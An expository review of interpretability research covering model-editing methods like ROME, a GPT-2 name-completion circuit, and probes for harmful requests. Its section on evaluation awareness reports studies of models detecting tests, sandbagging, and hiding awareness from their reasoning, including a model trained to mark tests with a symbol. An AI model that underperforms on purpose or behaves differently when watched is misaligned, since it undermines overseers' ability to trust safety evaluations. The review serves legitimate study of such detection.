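On a standard question-answering test, ROME made GPT-2 XL give the new answer 99.8 percent of the time. This is weak evidence of where the old answer was stored, because the search chooses v\* to produce the new answer and could succeed at any layer whose output can still influence the answer. Meng and colleagues gave more weight to two other properties, that an edit carries over to paraphrases and that it leaves other subjects unchanged. Later tests with changed prompts targeted both properties.

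### Putting the edited sentence before another question

Meng and colleagues' benchmark, CounterFact, tests whether editing one fact in a model also changes its answers about similar subjects. Suppose an edit makes the model give English instead of French as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux. The model is then prompted for Montesquieu's native language, to check that it still finds "French" more probable than "English".

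Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, added only the edited sentence, "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", before the question about Montesquieu. The table shows how often the edited answer was more probable than the correct one. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, spreads the edit over several layers. The fine-tuning baseline trains a single layer on the new fact and limits how much its weights can change.

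| Model | Editing method | Question alone | Edited sentence in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | None | 17% | 37% |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning | 21% | 46% |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 18% | 60% |
| GPT-J | ROME | 21% | 67% |
| GPT-2 XL | None | 22% | 48% |
| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuning | 29% | 62% |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 23% | 68% |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 24% | 86% |

The rows for unedited models matter most because a prompt that mentions English makes "English" more likely in any model. The rise from 21 to 67 percent therefore overstates ROME's damage. Compared with unedited GPT-J, ROME added 4 points of intrusion on the question alone and 30 points with the sentence in front. On GPT-2 XL, it added 2 and 38 points, respectively.

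The added sentence contains Darrieux's name, so the edited layer outputs something close to v\* there. Later attention heads may then copy it into the answer about Montesquieu, which would explain the error. In another example from Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues, an edit moves the Louvre to Rome, and mentioning the Louvre then makes the model complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome". If this explanation is right, v\* changes answers it shouldn't, which would be a fault of the edit even if the layer does store facts. The control therefore weakens the claim that ROME changes one fact cleanly, but it is weaker evidence about where the fact was stored.

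Benchmarks of editing side effects can also check whether a model has kept an answer it never gave. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) found that only about 33 percent of the relevant items in ZsRE, a widely used dataset, matched Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers before any edit.

### Reversed relations, synonyms and grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, set a stricter test for a successful edit. If an edit changes the capital of Canada to Rome, the model should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". If an edit changes the philosopher Anaxagoras's field to linguistics, the model should also call him a linguist. The table shows the percentage of ROME edits that passed.

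| Changed wording | Model | Original wording | Changed wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital relations, reversed | GPT-2 XL | 96–100 | 24–25 |
| Capital relations, reversed | LLaMA-2 7B | 100 | 33–34 |
| Field of work, given as an occupation | GPT-2 XL | 100 | 52 |
| Field of work, given as an occupation | LLaMA-2 7B | 100 | 58 |

In one example, an edit made GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

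A model with a separate memory for each direction would fail the reversal test even if Meng and colleagues' hypothesis were true. They proposed that the lookup starts from the subject, so editing what "Canada" retrieves need not affect what "Rome" retrieves. *But is it really in Rome*, an informal check of ROME, also found that its edits work in only one direction. The occupation test is stronger evidence against the hypothesis because the subject is the same and only the form of the answer differs. A stored fact about Anaxagoras should support both forms, but a vector optimized to produce the word "linguistics" may support only one. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports a similar failure on negated prompts and suggests that edits may reach the target word through shortcuts unrelated to meaning.

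Niu and colleagues also applied the knowledge-neuron method to grammar. In BERT, it identified one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Switching off the plural neuron made plural words less likely, but it had the same effect on "scattered", which is grammatical with singular nouns too but more common with plural ones. The neuron seems to track which words occur together rather than a rule of grammar. Switching off these neurons also rarely changed which word the model rated more likely, and it lowered accuracy by at most 5.2 points. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite earlier results in which such edits succeeded between 1.7 and 47.9 percent of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

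Their search adjusted its threshold until two to five neurons remained, so the small number is partly built into the method. When causal tracing was applied to grammar, the separation between an early MLP site and a late attention site disappeared. It was also missing for many individual facts. A method that finds "knowledge neurons" for plural words as readily as for capital cities gives little reason to think that the neurons store knowledge. They do affect the output, which partly supports the claim that the model uses them but doesn't justify calling them knowledge neurons.

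### How an edit can succeed where no fact is stored

If causal tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. ROME achieved 99 percent of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at layer 6, and more than 96 percent at every other layer tested except the last. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent.

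*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) explains how an edit can work in a layer that plays no part in recalling the fact. A toy MLP with two internal numbers, d and m, shows the idea. d is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum, but the rest of the model doesn't use it. A positive m would push the answer toward "Paris", but m is 0 for both landmarks. The layer therefore doesn't normally affect which city the model names.

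Now a researcher runs the model on the Colosseum and patches in part of the activation from the Eiffel Tower, along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2. Patching replaces the Colosseum's component along v, which is −1/√2, with the Eiffel Tower's, which is 1/√2. The result is

(−1, 0) + (1/√2 + 1/√2) × (1, 1)/√2 = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

| What the researcher copies | (d, m) afterward | Effect on the answer |
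|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | None |
| Only d | (1, 0) | None |
| Only m | (−1, 0) | None |
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | None |
| The component along v | (0, 1) | Toward "Paris" |

The patch uses a difference in d, which has no effect, to switch on m, which normally stays off. Makelov and colleagues call m's route to the output a dormant pathway. A researcher who ran only the test in the last row of the table would conclude that v holds the model's knowledge of where landmarks are.

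They found this pattern in GPT-2 XL with 40 pairs of facts. Patching along optimized directions replaced the answer for one subject with the answer for another. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of each direction that has no effect on the MLP's output, and copying the whole MLP activation did almost nothing. They also proved that every patch along a single direction has a matching rank-one weight edit that gives the same output at that token. A successful ROME-style edit can therefore install a new answer in a layer that never stored the old one.

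Another interpretation is that the layer does carry the information, along two routes that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because almost every MLP layer between two communicating components would need such a pair of routes. Their result makes a successful edit weaker evidence that the edited layer stores the fact. It doesn't show that middle-layer MLPs store no facts, or that every ROME edit works through a dormant pathway.

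### Fact localization as of 2026

Later papers have reproduced the broad pattern from causal tracing. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the early MLP site and the late attention site in four models, including some that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Two other methods supported the early site. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduced the tracing results on Gemma-2-2B and used them to choose layers 3 to 10 for its edits.

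The precise location found for a fact depends on the prompt's wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), causal tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for a prompt beginning "You can find the Eiffel Tower", and layer 20 for one that called the tower an iconic structure. For other facts, the layer also varied but stayed in roughly the same region of the model. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) likewise challenge the assumption behind knowledge neurons and propose "query localization", in which the relevant neurons depend on the question.

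The evidence still supports the claim that early-to-middle MLPs contribute a lot to factual recall in several kinds of model when they process the end of a subject's name. Little evidence remains that a fact can be assigned to one layer or a few neurons regardless of how the prompt is worded.

### A circuit that completes "Mary"

The second claim concerns a circuit. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads, fills in the missing name after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the model preferred the right name in 99.3 percent of 100,000 examples. They described the procedure in three steps:

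1. Find all the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

Working backward from the output, they found 26 attention heads that account for most of the model's behavior on this task. At the second "John", duplicate token heads detect that the name has appeared before. S-inhibition heads carry this signal to the end of the prompt, where it reduces attention to "John". Name mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The remaining heads support these roles, act as backups or make "Mary" less likely.

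To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on sentences that contain three different names. This removes information about which name is repeated but keeps the grammar. The circuit did the task nearly as well as the full model, although it failed their most demanding tests of whether it was missing anything.

### A second "Mary"

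If the circuit works as the three-step description says, inserting "Mary was happy" between the two clauses should make it fail. Both names would then occur twice, so step 2 would remove both and leave nothing to output. Wang and colleagues had tested the full model on similar sentences and seen its performance drop, but they had not run the circuit on them.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran both on 200 prompts of each kind. Some prompts also had Mary sitting on a bench, so her name appeared three times and John's twice. If the heads suppress the most repeated name, the answer to those prompts should be "John". The table gives the average logit difference between the right and wrong names, and a positive number means "Mary" scored higher.

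| Mentions of "Mary" | Full model | Original circuit alone | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

With two mentions, the full model still gave "Mary" the higher logit about 89 percent of the time. The isolated circuit did better than the full model, and with three mentions its logit difference was 2.6 times as large as the model's. The circuit therefore fails as an explanation, because it should reproduce the model's weaknesses as well as its successes.

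Nainani and colleagues traced the mismatch to the knockout procedure. On the original prompts, only the second "John" needed a path into the duplicate token heads, so the circuit contained no such path for other words. Knocking out everything outside the circuit therefore cut off the repeated "Mary". The isolated heads received a signal only about the duplicate "John", so they always suppressed the correct name. In the full model, one S-inhibition head split its attention about equally between the repeated "John" and the repeated "Mary". In the isolated circuit, the same head attended to "John" more than twice as much as to "Mary".

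The circuits found on the new prompts contained the same 26 heads. The only additions were connections from the repeated "Mary", 10 for prompts with two mentions and 20 for prompts with three. The enlarged circuits reproduced 77 and 78 percent of the full model's logit difference.

The heads kept largely the same roles on prompts that nobody had used to find them. But the rule proposed to describe what they compute, "remove every name that occurs more than once", failed because it leaves no answer on prompts where the model usually gives the right one. A graded version of the rule fits better. Repeating "Mary" also sends a signal that suppresses her name, which would explain why the model's preference shrinks with each mention without reversing.

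It is still unclear how the model chooses between two suppressed names. Even in the full model, some S-inhibition heads attended mostly to "John", which helps it choose. Word order also matters. Both the model and the enlarged circuit did better when "Mary" came first, and an early head attended mainly to whichever name came first.

### Circuits under other wordings

Later work on the same task found that word order affects the circuit even without extra mentions. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt that the model completed correctly. The circuits clustered by prompt format, with sentences that open with "Mary and John" separated from those that open with "John and Mary", so a single circuit for the task is partly an average over these clusters.

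These circuits may share a more general mechanism. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) looked for a small subspace of activations that carries the choice of name in GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models. The tests included sentence frames and names not used in the search. Removing the subspace lowered the AUROC for separating right from wrong names to between 0.52 and 0.55, close to chance, while removing a random subspace left it at 1.

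A circuit can agree with the model on most prompts and still be a wrong explanation of its behavior. In the data for *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), the model chose the wrong name on 640 of 60,000 prompts. A circuit that always chose the right name would match the model almost 99 percent of the time but reproduce none of its errors.

The knockout method also affects other comparisons between prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that, on one task, circuits' accuracy was 0.016 to 0.029 higher on inputs in the frequency range used to find them. This advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the knocked-out activations with zeros or averages instead of values from other inputs. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, they extracted 75 circuits from five models under varied conditions, and each circuit kept at least 80.9 percent of its model's accuracy.

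Changed prompts can also show where a circuit stops working. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tested a circuit for subject-verb agreement that scored 83 percent on its original sentences. It still scored between 81 and 88 percent with added adjectives, opening phrases or longer distracting phrases. Its score dropped only when an adverb came between the distracting noun and the verb, which suggests that the circuit's last components work only when the verb directly follows a noun phrase.

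## Probes for evaluation awareness tested with rewritten prompts

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. In 2025, researchers began using probes to detect it in models' activations, and some compared models by their probes' scores. Later experiments with rewritten prompts showed that these scores depend heavily on the prompt's layout and on the wording used to build the probe. There is good evidence that models often notice tests, but much less evidence that these probes measure when they do.

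### Why testers want to read it from activations

Developers test models for dangerous abilities before release, and the results are useful only if a model behaves the same way with real users. A model that recognized a test could hide an ability by answering badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It could also refuse harmful requests that it would otherwise carry out.

Testers usually search a model's written reasoning for remarks about tests, but a model may notice a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute for two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When testers asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Opus 4.6 had a detection rate of 45.5 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned a test unprompted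 only 2.3 percent of the time, compared with 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5. Asking the model directly is also flawed because the question hints that there is a test.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, tried to avoid both problems by reading the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They built their main probe from pairs of texts that ask whether the model knows it is being evaluated. One text in each pair ends with the letter for "yes" and the other with the letter for "no". The probe's direction is the difference between the average activations at those two letters. To score a new prompt, they take the dot product of that direction with the activation at each token and average the results.

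Nguyen and colleagues tested the probe on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), half labeled "testing" and half labeled "deployment", meaning real use. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. They concluded that the model internally represents the difference between tests and real use. The probe also classified 37 to 100 percent of the prompts in each of four sets of deception tests as test-like, which suggested that models may represent such tests as artificial.

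These controls address length and punctuation, but not vocabulary or layout. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that prompts classified as tests often had more structure, and that the probe misclassified some users' math questions as tests. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) use a probe's score as a measure of realism and rewrite test prompts to resemble real use. Their rewrites raised the average score by 30 percent on 371 role-playing prompts. If a probe responds to layout, however, a rewrite could raise the score without making the test harder to recognize.

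### Conflicting trends with model size

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. They reported that evaluation awareness increases predictably with model size, following a power law, and suggested using this relationship to forecast deceptive behavior in larger models. They left Qwen models out of the main analysis because of unusual results, which they linked to reports that those models had seen benchmark questions in training.

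Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 models, including six Qwen 2.5 models, and found no such law. In the Gemma 2 family, AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. In Qwen 2.5, it rose to 0.792 at 3 billion, fell to 0.690 at 7 billion and partly recovered in larger models. The highest score, 0.873, came from a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters. When asked to classify the same prompts, that model was right 50.8 percent of the time, about chance, and 40 percent of its responses were unusable.

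### User requests rewritten as exam questions

Most test prompts come from benchmarks, which have a recognizable format, while most examples of real use come from chats. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated format from purpose with a two-by-two design, in which evaluation and deployment prompts each appear in both benchmark and casual formats.

The benchmark questions came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which test general knowledge, science and math. The casual user requests were first messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. For the third cell, a language model rewrote suitable ShareGPT requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The fourth cell, "casual evaluation", used opening lines from MuTual, a dataset for testing reasoning about dialogue.

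The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the casual requests 113, so a probe could have told them apart by length alone. Devbunova therefore sorted the benchmark questions into 30 length ranges and drew the same number of casual requests from each range, giving 1,076 prompts of each kind. The probes used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activation at the last token. The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and casual requests, while the paired probe was trained on all four groups. The table shows how often each probe at layer 24 classified a prompt as evaluation.

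| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from the dialogue dataset | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Casual user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe classified almost all the rewritten user requests as tests. Its error rate was 94.3 to 94.6 percent at the other layers reported, so the choice of layer does not explain the errors. Making the requests sound academic without changing their structure had almost no effect. Some rewrites accidentally included answers, but removing these raised the share classified as tests from 55–70 to 94–95 percent.

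These results refute the claim that a probe trained on benchmark questions and chats isolates the purpose of a prompt. The probe may still correctly track how the model classifies a prompt, because the model itself may misclassify a request as a test when it is laid out like an exam, as in the invented example of exam and chat prompts. The "deployment" label can't rule this out, since it records only where the request came from.

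### What paired training may have learned

Devbunova interprets the paired probe's success as evidence that it learned the underlying concept. However, each of the four groups came from a different source or was produced in a different way, so the probe could have learned to recognize the groups instead. The dialogue lines, which Devbunova calls a proxy, are a particular concern because an opening line such as a greeting may contain no sign of a test, especially without the question that follows the dialogue.

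A linear probe has more than enough freedom to do this. Let μ₁ to μ₄ be the average activations of the four groups, and let each yᵢ be 1 for evaluation or −1 for deployment. A probe with weights w and offset b gives every group's average the desired score if

w · μᵢ + b = yᵢ for i = 1, 2, 3, 4.

That is four equations with 4,097 unknowns, because this model's activations have 4,096 dimensions. A solution exists for any labeling of the groups, as long as the four averages do not lie in one plane. If the prompts in each group have similar activations, such a probe will also classify most individual prompts correctly. It might do equally well on an arbitrary grouping, such as separating benchmark questions and casual requests from everything else.

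Devbunova tested the paired probe on held-out prompts from the same four groups. The result does little to show whether the probe detects evaluation or the groups themselves, because either kind of probe would pass this test as easily. Both probes also classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as deployment. Those prompts are tests, so a probe that detects purpose should have classified some of them as evaluation. It is hard to explain why the model would recognize every opening line of an everyday conversation as a test but not these prompts, though it may not recognize them.

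The claim about paired training therefore remains unresolved. A more informative check would use casual prompts that are clearly part of a test and come from sources not used in training.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used Devbunova's prompts to study models' own classifications. The best of 32 runs reached an AUROC of only 0.622. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell from 0.644 on ordinary transcripts to 0.491, so it too seems to rely on benchmark format. But the dialogue lines may also lower these scores, because a model that classifies "casual evaluation" as ordinary conversation is marked wrong.

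In another experiment by Nayan and colleagues, probes seemed much less sensitive to wording. Rewriting SAD prompts lowered one Gemma model's own accuracy from 57.5 to 33.8 percent, while probes trained on the original prompts kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. The information the probes use therefore remained after the rewrites, but it may not be about evaluation. The two halves of SAD differ in subject as well as purpose, and rewrites that preserve meaning don't change the subject.

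### The same tasks with 36 pairs of framings

As a different control, Noël varied the prompts that define the direction. Noël wrote six introductions that describe a test and six that describe ordinary use, and put each before the same task text. Pairing every test introduction with every ordinary-use one gives 36 pairs. The direction for each pair is the difference between the average activations for its two introductions. Noël scored all 36 directions on SAD.

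The score is the largest |AUROC − 0.5| across layers. The table gives scores for four Qwen2.5 models with three of the pairs. All three pairs use the same test introduction, which tells the model that human supervisors are watching the session, and differ only in the description of ordinary use. The correlation is with the logarithm of model size.

| Description of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
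|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Request to a production service | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would conclude that evaluation awareness grows with model size if they used the first description, and that it shrinks if they used the third. Across all 36 pairs, the correlations ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, and 21 were positive and 15 negative. Chaudhary and colleagues' correlation and Manek's both fall within this range, so wording alone could produce their disagreement.

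A correlation across four models can easily be positive or negative by chance. Noël therefore split the test prompts in half at random and compared how steeply scores rose or fell with model size in each half. Across the 36 pairs, the slopes from the two halves had a correlation of 0.874, after an adjustment for using half the prompts. This suggests that the trend differs between pairs but is fairly repeatable for any given pair.

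Simple arithmetic suggests why. Suppose the average activation is t + e after the test introduction and u after the other, where t represents "this is a test" and e and u represent everything else about the two introductions. The direction is then

(t + e) − u = t + (e − u).

Using the same tasks on both sides cancels out the effect of the tasks, but not the other differences between the introductions. In the third pair, for example, the introductions differ in formality and privacy as well as in whether there is a test. Adding more tasks doesn't remove e − u, because it is the same for every task.

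The directions fit this account. Directions built from the same pair of introductions but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means they point the same way. Directions built from different pairs of introductions had a similarity of only 0.375.

### Why more framings help and more test prompts do not

Noël then estimated how much each part of the experiment contributes to the variation in scores. The model contributes if one model scores higher than another on average over all framings and test prompts, and the framing contributes if it raises every model's score. The rest includes interactions, such as a framing that raises one model's score but lowers another's. For the four Qwen2.5 models, average differences between models accounted for only 0.8 percent of the variance.

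Effects that are the same for every model do not disturb a comparison between models, but interactions do. Noël's measure of reliability leaves out the common effects:

R = Vₘ / (Vₘ + Vₘf/k + Vₘi/n + Vᵣ/(kn)).

Here k is the number of framing pairs and n is the number of blocks of test prompts. Vₘ is the variance from lasting differences between models, Vₘf is the variance from models responding differently to framings, Vₘi is the variance from models responding differently to test prompts, and Vᵣ is the remaining variance. R would be 1 if the models' scores differed only because of lasting differences between models.

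With one pair of framings, R was 0.018. Unlimited test prompts would remove the last two terms in the denominator but leave Vₘf unchanged, so R would rise only to 0.021, which implies that Vₘf is about 47 times as large as Vₘ. More test prompts would make the score for the chosen framing more precise, but the ranking would still depend on which framing was chosen. The smallest model ranked first with 11 of the 36 pairs and the largest with 14. Unlimited framings would raise R to 0.541, because differences between framings would average out.

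These estimates come from four models with at most 7 billion parameters, so the figure of 0.8 percent may not hold for other models. Noël repeated the experiment on two other families, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. The correlation with size was again positive under most framings and negative under others. Reliability ranged from 0.012 to 0.263 across the three families, well below the conventional standard of 0.80.

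Chaudhary and colleagues' correlation between probe scores and model size also held up in one check. Their method picks the best layer for each model, which raises scores even if a direction is meaningless. Subtracting that advantage lowered the correlation only from 0.600 to 0.561. Noël could not test different framings on all 15 of their models, so this check doesn't show whether another framing would reverse the trend. The framing experiment weakens the claim that probe scores rise with model size, but it doesn't show that awareness itself fails to rise.

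### Scores from a direction with no evaluation content

Noël also applied the random flips that Luo and colleagues used on their steering vector. Starting from Manek's published prompts, Noël randomly flipped which of the two opposite answers to each question counted as "evaluation", so the directions carried no consistent information about tests. Across four Qwen2.5 models and two prompt formats, these scrambled directions still scored 70 to 116 percent of the published values, and they beat the published value in two of the eight cases. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they averaged 0.220 and 0.203, while the published score was 0.190.

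A meaningless direction can score well partly because of the test set. The "testing" half of SAD consists of artificial multiple-choice questions, and the "deployment" half consists of real user requests. Words such as "choice" and "would" are typical of the testing half, and "write" and "message" are typical of the deployment half, so Noël's word counts separated the two almost perfectly. The activations also differ so much that even an arbitrary direction at a single layer separates the halves with an average AUROC of about 0.60, and choosing the best layer raises the score further.

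None of the four Qwen models beat the scrambled directions by two standard deviations with both prompt formats, so it is unclear whether their published scores reflect evaluation awareness at all. Nguyen and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model may be different, because its probe scored 0.316 above chance, well above the scrambled scores for the Qwen models. However, a larger model could also have higher scrambled scores. Their random control does not rule this out, because it used unrelated random vectors at one layer rather than scrambled pairs and a search over layers.

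### Matched pairs and steering

Later studies give some support to the idea that models have usable information about tests. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built directions from 16 pairs of prompts that differ mainly in whether they mention a real user or an AI evaluator. In each of six models with 7 billion to 49 billion parameters, the directions separated benchmark prompts from user chats with an AUROC above 0.7 in at least one layer. Random directions did not do as well.

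Matched pairs make the direction less likely to represent topic or length, but the test prompts still differed in topic, style and length. The scores were also poor predictors of when a model would mention a test. Across individual prompts, the correlation was always below 0.19, and for four of the six models it was lower than for random directions. Few responses mentioned a test, which makes a strong correlation harder to find.

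Adding the direction to the activations raised Qwen3-8B's average score by about 1.5 points, but Olmo3-32B's by only 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 3 for how clearly a response shows awareness of a test. This is evidence that the direction can influence talk about evaluation. It is weaker evidence that the model uses the direction to recognize tests, since steering toward a topic may simply make a model mention it.

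Effects on other behavior are more informative. In experiments that Donnelly and colleagues describe, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, during tests but not in real use. Steering the model toward "deployment" made it add fewer type hints. A vector that only promotes the word "deployment" would not obviously have this effect. The result is evidence that the direction causally affects behavior in a model trained to act differently during tests, but other models might not use it the same way.

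Nayan and colleagues found effects without such special training. Steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three layers raised or lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, and random vectors had no such effect. But steering toward "evaluation" made the model less safe, the opposite of what one would expect if it behaved better when it noticed a test. The experiment does not explain how the direction affects safety.

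Nguyen and colleagues had less success steering with their own probe direction. They instructed their model to sandbag on questions about hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 58.6 to 15.6 percent. Steering with the probe direction recovered less than 5 percent of the loss, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83 percent. Steering with the best SAE feature recovered 25 percent, but a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered almost 22 percent. A partial recovery is therefore weak evidence that steering changed the model's evaluation awareness.

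### A model trained to mark the tests it recognizes

Most of these studies label a prompt by its source, although a model can mistake a user's request for a test or fail to recognize a real test. Donnelly and colleagues tried to label prompts by whether the model itself recognizes a test. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 artificial documents describing models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe someone is testing them. Further training discouraged the model from discussing tests or the symbol in its reasoning.

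The model's use of the symbol depended on more than format. On MMLU, the model used it in 99.7 percent of answers, but in 0.1 percent when the system prompt said the interaction was not an evaluation. On HarmBench, a system prompt that announced an evaluation raised the symbol's use from 5.0 to 94.3 percent.

Without such an announcement, the model seemed to rely mainly on whether a prompt looked like an exam question. It used the symbol far more on multiple-choice benchmarks than on most safety tests. The symbol was also more common on prompts where the original model remarked on test-like questions, but not where it suspected the user's intentions. This somewhat supports the alternative reading of Devbunova's result, in which a rewritten user request really does look like a test to the model. But the further training paired the symbol with benchmark prompts and left it out of user chats,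 so it may have strengthened the link between the symbol and the format.

Other models may use different cues. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that, in scenarios where an AI agent could act against its developers' wishes, the plausibility of the task affects evaluation awareness more than the realism of the scenario does.

Donnelly and colleagues then took a direction built from Hua and colleagues' 16 pairs and tested it as both a steering vector and a probe. The first three columns of numbers show how often the model used the symbol. The last column shows how well the direction predicted that use from activations just before the model began reasoning.

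| Prompts | No steering | Steered toward evaluation | Steered toward deployment | AUROC as a probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, real user chats | 14.8% | 37.5% | 0.9% | 0.48 |
| BBH, reasoning problems | 63.2% | 62.6% | 37.9% | 0.93 |
| EvalAwareBench, tests of awareness | 11.7% | 56.4% | 0.2% | 0.49 |
| Triggers, prompts with evaluation cues | 4.8% | 45.7% | 0.0% | 0.44 |

On three of the four sets, the direction strongly influenced the symbol but predicted it no better than chance. The exception is BBH, where the prompt's first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. A direction can therefore be a useful control handle, in Joshi and colleagues' sense, without measuring whether a model has recognized a particular test.

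The best of ten probes, built from reasoning in which the original model had mentioned tests, had a median AUROC of 0.661 across the four sets. It reached 0.794 on user chats but stayed near chance on EvalAwareBench and Triggers. Donnelly and colleagues built all the probes on the original model and applied them to the trained one, so some of the failures may reflect changes from the extra training. A probe built on the trained model might do better.

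## Probes for harmful requests tested against simple word statistics

Companies also use probes to screen requests for harmful content. These probes rest on the claim that a model's activations for harmful and harmless requests form clearly separate groups, so the model represents harmfulness and a simple classifier can detect it. Tests that changed the content of requests but kept their phrasing showed that many of these probes respond largely to phrasing and vocabulary. Probes sometimes clearly outperformed classifiers that read only the text, and sometimes did no better.

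### Near-perfect separation

In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) fitted a direction to 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in each of 12 small models. The directions reached an average AUROC of 0.982. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues report accuracies up to 99 percent. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) concludes that activations already contain safety-relevant information in linearly separable form.

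Studies that probe for harmful requests usually take their harmful and harmless examples from different datasets. Llorente-Saguer took the harmful training requests from AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of general-purpose instructions. AdvBench requests all end in a full stop and Alpaca requests usually don't, so a classifier that looks only at the final punctuation mark separates them almost perfectly. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation, but the two sets also differ in topic and wording, and those differences are much harder to remove.

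The direction also depended on how Llorente-Saguer combined the activations. Taking the maximum over all tokens and using only the last token gave directions about 73 degrees apart. Both directions separated the requests well, and Llorente-Saguer concluded that probing finds a direction specific to the procedure rather than a unique feature for harm.

### Familiar and unseen requests

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. The probes read the last token's activation in the final layer. On new requests from the datasets used in training, they were over 98 percent accurate. The paper then trained probes on harmless requests from Alpaca and one of two harmful sets, and tested them on entirely different datasets. The table gives the range of accuracy across the seven models, in percent.

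| Harmful set used in training | Familiar data | Dolly (all harmless) | HarmBench (all harmful) | AdvBench (all harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99–100 | 79–88 | 11–31 | 12–43 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99 | 89–95 | 0–8 | 0–15 |

The probes missed most of the harmful requests in the unseen sets, possibly because of differences in sentence form. A probe trained to separate ForbiddenQuestions from Alpaca's instructions might partly be separating questions from instructions, and AdvBench consists of instructions. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

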